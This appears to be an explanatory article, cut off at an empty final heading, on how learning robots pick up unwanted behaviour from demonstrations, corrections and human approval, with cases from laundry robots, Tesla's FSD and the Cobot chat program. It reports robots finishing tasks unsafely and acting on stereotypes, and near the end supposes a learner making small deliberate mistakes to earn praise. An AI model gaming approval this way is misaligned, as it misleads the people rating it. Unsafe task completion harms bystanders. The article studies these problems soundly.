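# How robots learn unwanted behaviour from people and unpredictable surroundings

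## How do robots learn from people, and what counts as unwanted behaviour?

Robot learning is the branch of robotics in which a machine's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Much of that data comes from people, who steer robots through tasks, judge their attempts, take over when an attempt goes wrong, and live or work where the robots operate. Any of these contacts can teach a robot something useful, but it can also teach the robot something nobody intended, which may harm people who had no part in the teaching.

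Training changes the robot's policy, the rule for turning what it senses into what it does. This rule is now usually a neural network. In the newest household robots, it is often a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, treat RT-2 as the turning point for these models. Its developers trained it in 2023 on web images and text, along with recordings of robots at work.

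Unwanted behaviour is behaviour that harms, endangers, deceives or obstructs people, or that the robot's makers and users would reject if they saw it. This covers much more than injury. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) lists a user's mistaken belief that the robot cares for them, excessive reliance on it, and violations of privacy or dignity among the possible harms. The definition includes "if they saw it" because much of a robot's training depends on people observing its behaviour.

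A user owns, instructs or works with the robot. A bystander is near the robot or affected by it, but does not use it and has not agreed to take part. If a grandmother asks a robot for tea and a neighbour drops in while it is carrying the cup, the grandmother is a user and the neighbour is a bystander.

### One laundry-folding robot, step by step

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American company Physical Intelligence, describes in detail how a robot learned to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The robot had three cameras and two arms, each with a gripper.

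The training starts with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing a task or steering a robot through it. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of them, from many tasks and many kinds of robot. The usual way to exploit such recordings is imitation learning: the network learns to reproduce the actions that people took. Most vision-language-action models learn this way, according to Li and colleagues, who write the quantity that training should make small as

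$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

averaged over the recordings. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $a_t$ is the person's action at moment $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot had sensed up to then, and $l$ is the instruction. The sum shrinks as the policy assigns a higher probability to whatever the person did. Nothing in it depends on whether the person did it well. A demonstrator who swings the robot's arm low across a table teaches the swing along with the fold, much as a car that learns from human drivers can pick up their bad habits.

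Amin and colleagues partly avoid this in the first, broad phase of training, where a second network grades the demonstrated actions. But when they tune the robot for a particular task, they mark every demonstrated action as good because they found that this gave slightly better results.

Next the robot attempts the task by itself. One complete attempt is a rollout, and a person records whether it succeeded. That label determines the reward, the number that training should make as large as possible over time. Learning by trying actions and repeating those that brought more reward is reinforcement learning. The reward for the laundry robot is very plain:

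- each time step costs one point;
- a last step that ends in success costs nothing;
- a last step that ends in failure costs a large fixed penalty.

So the quickest success gets the best total. But the label comes only at the end, after thousands of motor commands, so the engineers use the second network, called a value function, to work out which commands helped. It predicts from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot got 20 steps closer in ten steps, so those actions have an "advantage" of +10. If the second prediction had been 95, the advantage would have been −5. The engineers tag an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise. They train the policy on both kinds of action, with the tag as an extra input, and then run the robot with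 the tag set to "positive".

This calculation does not include the comfort of people nearby. If an arm passes close to someone's face but still gets the shirt onto the pile in time, the total is the same as for a careful fold, unless the labeller notices and marks the attempt a failure. The label can reflect any standard, but only if someone thinks to include it. For espresso, the team counted an attempt as successful only if the robot avoided critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee.

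In one experiment, the team tightened the standard for success so that a folded T-shirt counted only if its collar was centred and facing up. Each attempt began from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of practice, with 600 attempts in each, the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time, without any new demonstrations or human takeovers. This is encouraging for removing robots' bad habits, although someone first had to notice the habit and include it in the definition of success.

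A success label is a limited form of approval because it gives only one yes or no for minutes of movement. Other forms give more detail. Li and colleagues, for example, describe training on comparisons between pairs of attempts, and point out that feedback on physical attempts is expensive to collect.

People also shape the policy through corrections, which are interventions in what the robot is doing by word, gesture, push or takeover. At Physical Intelligence, an expert watches some of the rollouts and takes over the controls when the robot seems about to make a mistake. Amin and colleagues tag every corrective action "positive", whatever the value function predicts. They state the assumption that "human experts always provide good corrective actions", but acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality. This looks like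 the most vulnerable part of the design, since a careless takeover is labelled as good behaviour in the training data.

On the harder laundry task and on making espresso, practice on the robot more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved failures. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot became about 50 percent more productive over two rounds of 300 rollouts without any corrections.

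The last and least deliberate human influence is how people react to a working robot. They step back, move a cup or hold a door. A rollout ends sooner when someone clears the way, so it earns a higher total reward. Amin and colleagues measured folding, coffee and box tasks, so their paper is no evidence that a robot learned to exploit this. But their reward does not distinguish time saved by the robot's skill from time saved by a person getting out of the way.

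Another maker's reward can also favour speed. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, uses a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Its formulation includes a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per step, success after 100 steps is worth 0.37 and success after 200 steps is worth 0.13, so the robot gets more reward for finishing sooner. The formulation also allows a factor of exactly 1, which removes this incentive.

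### Why a home is not a factory cell

Most of this would be less worrying in an industrial robot, which often stands behind a fence. Winfield and colleagues point out that operators of industrial robots take training courses and follow strict safety protocols, and that the workspace suits the robot. Care robots and robot toys go to children, elderly people and people with disabilities, who get little preparation. These users are unpredictable, and so are the visitors, pets and furniture around them. Streets are unpredictable too, so Winfield and colleagues count automated cars among the robots that operate in society.

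Changing surroundings cause distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it meets in use. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), the company's account of the model behind its home humanoid NEO, remarks that a home is never in exactly the same configuration twice. For a policy that learns by imitation, small differences can compound. For example, if a robot handling a garment closes its gripper a centimetre too far to the left, the sleeve ends up in a position that no demonstrator ever left it in. The robot's next movement is then a worse guess, which leaves the cloth even further from anything in the recordings. AgiBot's *SOP* (2026) describes this compounding of errors, which is a large part of why the company's engineers and others value corrections. Corrections can show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes, which an expert's flawless demonstration never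 does.

Practice can also miss rare events. Suppose a toddler grabs the cloth in one fold out of 10,000. A practice round of 300 rollouts has about a 3 percent chance of including such a case. A thousand robots in homes, each folding ten items a day, would together encounter it about once a day. Factory accidents suggest that exceptional moments matter. In a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, cited by Winfield and colleagues, only about 20 percent happened while the machinery was running automatically and undisturbed.

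More testing before sale gives only limited protection against events like these. Makers have therefore turned to the data robots generate in use, so it is important to know exactly when a robot learns.

### Before delivery, between updates, or on the spot

Some learning happens during development, before anyone outside the company has the robot. Some happens through periodic retraining, in which the maker uses recordings from robots in use to train a new version of the policy, then sends it to the robots as an update. In live learning, the policy changes while the robot is working, so what a child does to it in the morning can change how it behaves that afternoon. The main difference for safety is whether anyone can test the new behaviour before the robot uses it around people.

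Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence report that they collect a batch of data, retrain the model and repeat, rather than updating the policy in real time. They say they do this for convenience, and they call real-time updating a promising direction for future work. They also start each round from the original general model instead of the previous round's version, because they found that this helped prevent drift.

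AgiBot has gone further towards live learning. *SOP*, short for scalable online post-training, describes a system in which a fleet of robots sends data from its attempts and any human takeovers to a learner in the cloud, which continually trains and sends out new versions of the policy. A new version typically reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches to it at a suitable break, such as the gap between two attempts. AgiBot's engineers say the robots wait so that a change of policy in mid-attempt doesn't corrupt the recorded data. Wang and colleagues built on this system with 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea, and report an average success rate of 95 percent, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports experiments with training fleets of up to 96 robots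 that shared policy updates during deployment, without experts supplying further examples of the right action.

The AgiBot robots' learning takes place in a data centre, and no robot rewrites its own policy in the middle of a fold. For somebody standing next to one, this differs little from learning on the spot, because a gap of tens of seconds leaves no time for a person to test each version.

NEO is harder to classify, but the training described here is compatible with periodic retraining. 1X trained its Redwood model on recordings from its offices and its employees' homes, some with a person steering the robot and some without. The model learned movements from successful demonstrations. 1X used failed attempts only to improve side-predictions, such as where the robot's hands and nearby objects are. Customers' homes now supply data too. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech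 report on the robot, explains that owners can book a session in which a 1X employee steers NEO through a chore it cannot yet do, and that each session improves the underlying model. Owners can decline to contribute data, according to the company's published answers quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

In January, however, 1X (2026) announced under the headline "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own" that the robot could now collect its own data and master new skills autonomously. The press release describes a video model that generates a picture of the task being done and a second model that converts the picture into movements. That may let NEO attempt a chore it has no examples of, but this counts as learning only if the policy changes afterwards. Data that a robot collects by itself can also be used in an ordinary batch update. The release does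 not describe a policy changing inside a customer's home.

So live learning in the strict sense appears to be rare. None of these three companies has described using it in a robot that it sells to households. *SOP* describes existing methods for improving such models as typically offline, limited to one robot or limited to one task, though a paper that introduces a new method has a reason to stress its novelty. Three companies are also a small sample, and Tesla, Figure and Google may do things differently. However, AgiBot's experiments show that very frequent updates now pose little technical difficulty.

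### Learned, designed in, remotely controlled or a fault?

In one of the first press trials of the robot NEO, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. SMARTmania reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, needed two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. An onlooker who didn't know about the operator might well have blamed the robot's training.

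The same movement can have four different causes, so a claim that a robot has learned something unwanted needs evidence against the other three.

| Cause | Meaning | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Training made the behaviour more likely | The same policy produces it on another healthy robot; a version from before the training does not; removing or relabelling the suspect data makes it disappear |
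| Designed in | An engineer or owner set a rule that produces it | A matching rule in the code or settings; the behaviour survives a change of policy and stops when someone changes the rule |
| Remotely controlled | A person was steering | A connection log; an indicator light; operator commands that match the movement |
| Fault | A part or program did not work as intended | Error records; a mismatch between the command and the movement; normal behaviour after repair |

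An observer could easily mistake NEO's design limits or remote control for learned behaviour. Its owner can mark rooms as off limits, so a NEO that stops at the bathroom door may not have learned to avoid bathrooms. Its maker, 1X, has also blocked cooking for now. Both restrictions are design decisions, as is a safety filter, a separate mechanism that blocks or alters a policy's action when it would break a set limit. When a 1X employee takes control, the rings of light at the robot's ears change colour, so anyone watching or filming can tell that it is being controlled remotely.

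Robot makers' videos are weaker evidence than they seem, because many have no label showing whether the robot was acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) covers ten makers' videos: three stated that the robot was acting autonomously, one had a partial label, five had no label, and one was not checked. Remote operation is common enough for the omission to matter. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese maker Unitree, like 1X, has told customers that most tasks will need a remote operator while the robots learn.

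Physical Intelligence's T-shirt experiment is close to good evidence of learning. The task and the starting position stayed the same, the training differed, and the collar came out differently. Events in homes and streets rarely permit such a clean comparison, and some have more than one cause. If engineers choose a reward that favours speed and the robot learns to rush, the rushing is learned but results from a design choice. If an operator steers NEO roughly and the recording is used to train the next update, behaviour that began as remote control may later become learned. Incompetence is also hard to classify. A policy that drops a glass unlike any in its training has failed to learn to hold such glasses, rather than learned to drop them, so the case counts as a fault unless somebody can show that training made dropping more frequent.

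Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who has collapsed at home while her care robot wanders about the room instead of calling for help. A recent update, trained on households with many false alarms, may have made the robot slower to call. The designers may have set a long waiting time, a remote operator may have been steering the robot, or a sensor may have failed. These causes need different remedies, and they would show up in the policy's version history, the settings, the connection log and the sensor record respectively. If the robot keeps no such records, or only its maker can read them, the family has to rely on the maker's goodwill to find out the cause.

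## What does a robot pick up when it copies people?

Because imitation learning scores a policy only on predicting what people did, the policy picks up habits in proportion to how common they are. Take a junction with a stop sign and no traffic in sight. Suppose 70 percent of the recorded drivers rolled through it at walking pace and 30 percent stopped. If the policy assigns a probability $q$ to rolling, its average loss at that junction is

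$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q=0.7$. Perfect training therefore gives a policy that matches the drivers' mix exactly. Had 70 percent of them stopped, the same calculation would have given 0.7 for stopping, so training reproduces a common bad habit as faithfully as a good one.

The car's behaviour then depends on how engineers turn these probabilities into movement. If the software picks an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, the car rolls through 70 percent of the time, like the drivers, but if it always takes the most likely action, the car rolls through every time. Some policies instead predict a single number and minimise the squared error. With rolling at 5 mph and stopping at 0, such a policy would cross at the average, 3.5 mph, which no driver did. Averaging can have much worse results. If half the drivers steer left around a pedestrian and half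 steer right, the average goes straight ahead. Many newer policies avoid this by generating one of the demonstrated options rather than their mean, but they also copy the bad options more faithfully.

The loss also doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. If one recorded moment in 10,000 shows a child's hand near the gripper, it has the same weight in the average as a moment with an empty table, so a policy can get that moment badly wrong and still have a very low average loss.

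### Small errors that grow

Small copying errors compound, as with the gripper that closes a centimetre too far to the left. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how bad this can get. Say a task has $T$ steps, and each step in which the robot does something wrong costs 1. The policy departs from the demonstrator's action with probability $\epsilon$ per step, measured in the situations the demonstrator met. After a first error at step $t$, the robot may be somewhere unfamiliar, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first error could happen gives

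$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\le\epsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of $\epsilon=0.001$ per step and a task of $T=100$ steps, the bound $\epsilon T^2$ is 10 wrong steps. If each error affected only the step in which it happened, the total would be $\epsilon T$, or 0.1. Doubling the length of the task doubles $\epsilon T$ and quadruples $\epsilon T^2$. At 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000 wrong steps, which the robot could not exceed even if it got every step wrong.

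Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot acts, a person labels the situations it reached with the action they would have taken, and the engineers add these labels to the recordings and retrain the robot. After several rounds, $\epsilon$ measures the robot's error in the situations it reaches itself. The bound then becomes roughly $u\epsilon T$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In a racing video game, extra laps by the expert did not help the ordinary imitator, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries from mistakes. The DAgger policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

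The constant $u$ matters a great deal for safety. A kart that drifts towards the edge can steer back, so $u$ is small and the error grows roughly as $\epsilon T$. If one irreversible mistake can spoil the rest of the task, as when a robot breaks a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

The quadratic bound is also a worst case, and actual robots may do much better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that learning from recordings alone can avoid quadratic growth under certain conditions, if engineers use the logarithmic loss above. Many current policies output a short sequence of movements at once, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong.

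None of this removes bad habits, because $\epsilon$ counts only departures from the demonstrator, not from safe behaviour. A driver who rolls through stop signs will also choose "roll" when labelling the situations the robot encounters, so DAgger would make the car copy that driver more reliably.

### Learning from the wrong cue

A robot can learn dangerous behaviour even from a flawless demonstrator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on, because this predicts the driver's braking in the recordings almost perfectly. But when the network drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so a pedestrian in the road does not make it brake. Covering the dashboard gives the network less information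 but makes it drive better, because it then has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

In one experiment, researchers displayed the player's previous action as a number on the screen of several Atari games. Programs trained to imitate the player from these screens played worse, although the number made the recorded actions easier to predict. The researchers also cite driving experiments in which a network that saw past camera frames drove worse than one that didn't, even though it better predicted human driving that was not in its training data.

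Testing a policy on recordings doesn't reveal this problem, because the dashboard light is as good a predictor in the test recordings as in the training recordings. A policy that wrongly relies on the light therefore scores well. De Haan and colleagues train on many different combinations of cues, then choose between them by asking an expert or letting the policy act, both of which require more than the original recordings.

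### Finishing the job unsafely

A robot can also do what its user asked and cause damage on the way. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 97 simulated tasks, each of which has at least one safe solution and at least one direct but unsafe one. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle leans on the can. Going straight for the can makes the bottle fall, but an ordinary benchmark still records a success because the can reaches the plate.

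They tested four policies on the same simulated arm: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two that also predict how the scene will change, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano Policy. Each policy attempted each task 30 times with the plain instruction, for a total of 11,640 rollouts. The policies completed the task in 33.74 percent of rollouts but completed it safely in only 9.84 percent, so 70.84 percent of the successful rollouts broke a safety requirement.

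| When the hazard matters | Tasks | Example | Completed | Completed safely | Share of completions that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moving the object | 27 | A bottle rests on the can | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | A stack of cans stands in the way | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After the task is done | 30 | An orange rolls off the plate | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |

Software checked for violations using the simulator's exact record of positions and contacts. Human reviewers watched 240 of the rollouts without seeing the software's labels and agreed with nearly all of those labels, so they look reliable. Luo and colleagues designed every task so that the obvious approach was dangerous, so the 70.84 percent figure doesn't estimate how often a household robot would do damage. The differences between policies are still informative. Cosmos3 completed far more of the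 tasks than GR00T, 52 percent against 11 percent, but its successes were only slightly less likely to be unsafe, at about 71 percent against 79 percent.

The policies may have copied careless people, or they may have lacked a safety objective. Luo and colleagues did not examine the training demonstrations, so their results cannot show that anyone taught the robots to topple bottles. The demonstrators may well have seldom faced a leaning bottle. If nearly all the recordings show people picking up free-standing objects, the rule "go straight for the named object" predicts the recorded actions almost perfectly. Toppling bottles would then be closer to causal confusion than to a copied bad habit.

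The effect of warnings fits this explanation. Adding a general request to work safely lowered the unsafe share of successes only to 69.98 percent. When the instruction described the specific hazard and the precaution to take, the policies completed 22.02 percent of tasks, and 73.16 percent of those successes were unsafe. Someone who had overlooked the bottle would surely have done better after being told about it. The policies may never have learned to clear an obstacle first, or the long instruction may have been too unlike those in their training.

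Plain imitation can produce safe behaviour without an explicit safety objective, provided the demonstrators encountered the hazards and handled them well. A penalty for unsafe behaviour is more useful where they didn't. *SafeVLA* trained a policy in simulation under a limit on safety costs, and reported about 84 percent lower cumulative costs than the best earlier method with no loss of task success. This suggests that a safety objective helps, but the policy also practised in hazardous scenes, so that experience may explain some of the improvement. A cleaner test would give two copies of one policy the same careful demonstrations, add the penalty to only one, and run both on SafeStage. Until someone runs that test, the most likely explanation is that the four policies lacked both the right examples and any reason in training to prefer the safe route.

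### Have Tesla's cars copied bad driving?

Cars are the obvious place to look for copied habits, because millions of people demonstrate driving every day, many of them badly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

The best-known bad habit of Tesla's FSD resembled that of impatient human drivers, but it came from a rule its engineers wrote, not from copying people. The software let cars cross all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping, under conditions such as a low speed limit and no moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians detected nearby. In February 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because of this feature and removed it with a software update.

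Later versions of FSD learn from people. Tesla's safety case for European approval, *Article 39*, describes the system's core as a neural network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". It lists the handling of traffic rules and signals among the "emergent properties" of this learning. So by Tesla's account, whether the car obeys a stop sign depends at least partly on what the network learned from drivers.

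That makes copied violations plausible. On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened investigation PE25012 into alleged traffic violations by Teslas, covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries in total. Most of the allegations are that cars entered junctions against a red light or moved into oncoming lanes. By 3 December complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Complaints are allegations, and opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

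Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved most of the deadlines to February, partly because the company still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to submit its records of software changes, and then NHTSA (2026) gave it until 17 April to submit its accounts of individual crashes. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, includes the opening of PE25012 but no upgrade, recall or closure. A different investigation into FSD in poor visibility, which is easy to confuse with this one in news coverage, has advanced further. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

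No published evidence from PE25012 links a violation to a copied habit. NHTSA's letter asked Tesla about causes, failure mechanisms, software changes and what FSD had perceived before each crash. None of its eleven requests specifically mentions the recordings of human driving. Tesla could mention them in its answer about causes, but it has an obvious interest in not doing so.

The violations don't look much like common human habits either, such as speeding or rolling through stop signs. Some of the cars apparently came to a complete stop at a red light and then drove into the junction while the light was still red, which few people do. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem. Repeated faults at one junction suggest a confusing signal layout or a map error, since a copied habit should appear at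 junctions everywhere. Causal confusion is another possible explanation. Drivers waiting at a light usually set off when the cars beside them do, so a network could learn to follow those cars instead of the signal. This is a guess, and checking it would require Tesla's logs and probably its older software versions.

Speeding is a better candidate for behaviour copied from people. Tesla wants permission for FSD to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. The company examined 708 randomly chosen European samples in which the car was over the detected limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. A network that learned from drivers who keep up with traffic would behave like this, but so would a car with a programmed maximum that rises with traffic speed. Tesla also describes the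 system as adjusting its maximum speed, which suggests the behaviour was programmed. According to the Swedish report *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, from Dagens PS, Tesla has promised that its cars will not exceed limits by more than 10 percent. If Tesla keeps that promise, a rule will override whatever the network learned from drivers who go faster.

In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about speeding near schools by Tesla's Robotaxis, a fleet of around 1,000 driverless taxis (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The file lists four reported incidents and no crashes, and NHTSA had yet to decide whether to grant the petition. The cars may have learned to speed from people, or they may have missed the signs or misjudged when the school-zone limit applied.

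Behaviour that looks copied from people can be a deliberate feature. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes in which Tesla lists slowing for speed cameras as a new feature and explains how to cancel it. Without those notes, a car that braked for a camera and then accelerated again would look as if it had copied the many drivers who do the same.

Better evidence would come from repeated drives through the same junctions. *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such drives, made at night in four Wisconsin cities, with the car's position recorded every tenth of a second. They tested a different Tesla feature, which came to a complete stop at stop signs and waited for the driver's permission to continue. The same method could measure how often each version of FSD rolls through stop signs.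 To show that FSD picked up the habit from people, Tesla would then have to retrain a version without data from drivers who rolled through and see whether the rolling stopped.

### Prejudice from people the robot never met

Robots also copy people who never meant to teach them. Vision-language-action models learn from web images and text, and can pick up the prejudices of the people who posted and captioned that material.

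Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested whether a robot would act on stereotypes, using a simulated arm. Its control system used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions. The researchers put blocks with photographs of people's faces in front of the arm and gave it commands such as putting the "criminal" block or the "doctor" block into a box. A photograph of a face can't show that someone is a criminal, so the right response was to leave the blocks alone. Instead, the robot picked Black men as criminals, and Latino men as janitors, about 10 percent more often than white men. When told to find the doctor, it was less likely to pick women than men.

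This is stronger evidence of learned behaviour than anything in the Tesla files. The researchers controlled the photographs and commands, no operator was steering, and the arm had learned its movements from examples with ordinary objects, so the web data is by far the most likely source. However, the commands strongly encouraged stereotyping, and household users don't usually ask a robot to pick out criminals. A more realistic worry is a robot that has to decide on its own whom to serve first or whom to treat as an intruder.

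In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025) gave language models the kinds of choices a robot's planning software might face, including whom to trust, how close to stand and whom to rescue. Some answers marked people described as "mute" as untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". Models also accepted harmful instructions, including taking away someone's mobility aid. No robot carried out these answers, and a safety filter might stop some of the resulting movements. The models are also older than those available in late 2026, so the results may not carry over to a new robot. But without repeating the tests, we can't assume that newer models are free of the problem.

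Robot makers are using more web data. Teslarati reports that version 15 of FSD shares a vision network with Tesla's Robotaxis and its humanoid robot Optimus, and that Tesla trained this network on millions of internet videos. A prejudice in that network could therefore reach three kinds of machine. This doesn't show that the cars or the humanoid treat people unequally, and a network that learns to recognise potholes from video won't necessarily pick up the associations that CLIP learned from captions.

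### Would better demonstrations solve the problem?

One obvious remedy is to train only on good examples, and makers already do this to some extent. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes Tesla staff grading clips of human driving, with instructions from Musk to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do. This may have helped. Tesla reports that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) have 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and says that FSD uses its indicators more. If FSD does drive better, the network has not simply copied the average driver. But Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and a human supervisor was there to prevent some of the crashes.

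Selecting good examples is difficult when a bad habit is very common. Suppose 95 percent of drivers roll through a certain kind of stop sign, and graders judge 95 percent of the clips correctly. Out of 10,000 clips, 500 show a full stop, and the graders keep 475 of these. They also wrongly keep 5 percent of the 9,500 rolling stops, which is another 475. Half of the clips they keep show the bad habit, and the company has thrown away about nine-tenths of its data. A second round of grading at the same accuracy would cut the share of rolling stops to 5 percent, as long as the graders' mistakes are independent. They might make the same mistakes if a slow roll looks like a full stop to everyone.

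The standard for a good demonstration also matters, because a robot can complete a task unsafely. 1X trained Redwood's movements on successful demonstrations. If someone used all the successful rollouts from Luo and colleagues' main SafeStage test as demonstrations, seven in ten would contain a safety violation. Graders would have to check for hazards such as a toppled bottle as well as whether the can is on the plate, and they can only check for hazards they have thought of.

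Strict selection can even make drift worse, because it removes recoveries along with mistakes. A better approach is to keep recordings in which someone makes an error and corrects it, while making sure the policy learns the recovery and not the error. Physical Intelligence's positive and negative tags are one way to do this, though the tags can be wrong if the value function or the person correcting the robot is wrong.

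Even perfect grading of demonstrations would not prevent every error. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the driver brakes correctly every time, but the network still learns to brake in response to the dashboard light. Curating more recordings of the same kind cannot fix that. Engineers need examples in which the misleading cue and the right action do not occur together, or they need to watch what the policy does when it is in control. Web data is also difficult because no team of graders can look through all of it, and an offensive caption is much easier to filter out than a slight tendency across millions of ordinary ones.

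Better demonstrations are still useful, and are probably the easiest way to remove a habit that a grader can see in a single clip, such as a rolling stop or an arm that swings low over the table. But someone has to decide which demonstrations are good. Tesla considers it appropriate for a car to exceed the speed limit when the traffic around it does, and many drivers would agree. A parent waiting outside a school might disagree, but the company's graders choose the clips.

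## What does a robot learn when people's approval is its reward?

People can also train a robot by judging what it does by itself, instead of choosing which human examples it copies. A thumbs-up, a word of praise or the press of a button then serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. This is useful because someone who could never steer a robot arm through folding a shirt can still tell whether the shirt is well folded. But the robot learns from people's opinions of its behaviour, which depend on what they can see and what they expected.

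### Cobot and its 254 trainers

An early example involves software rather than a robot. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, in *Cobot*, describe a program that took part in LambdaMOO, an online world made entirely of text. Its users move between rooms, chat, and type commands such as "hug" to act on each other. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public room that usually held between five and twenty people. From May to October 2000, it chose every few minutes from nine actions:

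- staying silent;
- four ways of starting a conversation, which were to propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from either section of the *Boston Globe*;
- two versions of the "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces a theme and everyone who agrees joins in;
- remarking on the mood of the room;
- introducing two users who had not yet interacted in front of it.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" in response. A hug also counted as a weak reward, and a spank as a weak punishment. Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or about one in 20. Some of that feedback was misdirected. Cobot also answered questions, and a user who hugged it for a good answer unknowingly rewarded its latest roll call.

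Most people soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer. For most users, Cobot learned to choose almost evenly among the nine actions. But one person, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and loved roll calls. Cobot's learned policy for M gave the two roll-call actions a combined probability of 0.99, compared with 0.22 if it had chosen evenly among all nine. Nearly all of that probability must have gone to one of the two, because the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, was only 0.03. An even split between them would have given about 0.7.

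M provided nearly a fifth of the feedback, so a single policy trained on everyone's ratings might have led Cobot to start roll calls constantly. Because Isbell and colleagues expected a few users to dominate the feedback, they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of whoever was present. With ten people in the room, equal weights and only M having a preference, Cobot would choose M's favourite action about 20 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when M is away. In the records, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls when M arrived, and its choices became more evenly spread again when M left.

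This protection depends on other people being present. "User P" followed Cobot to its home room, where it was usually alone, and trained it there. A household may also have only one or two people who ever rate the robot, and the mixture has no policy that reflects the preferences of a visitor who has never rated it. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that some users complained about the extra messages. Those users could silence Cobot for a while with a command the programmers had built in, but Cobot had not learned to leave people alone.

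### Why the reward fell while the learning worked

Engineers usually judge reinforcement learning by whether the average reward rises. Cobot's average reward fell, even though its policies for M and another keen trainer, "User S", closely matched what those two had rewarded.

Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the falling average. People got bored, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by August. People also stopped giving feedback once Cobot did what they wanted. Both M and S rated it less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot was now choosing the actions they liked. A falling average alone therefore doesn't show whether users are satisfied or have given up on the machine.

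Using people's approval as a reward could also give a robot an incentive to make mistakes. Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, cite earlier experiments in which people gave less feedback over time but gave more again when the learner made mistakes. If some of that extra feedback is praise for recovering, a robot that maximises total praise could earn more by occasionally making small mistakes. Nobody reports that Cobot did this, and its average reward fell, which suggests that it had not found a way to keep earning as much praise.

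### How people actually give reward

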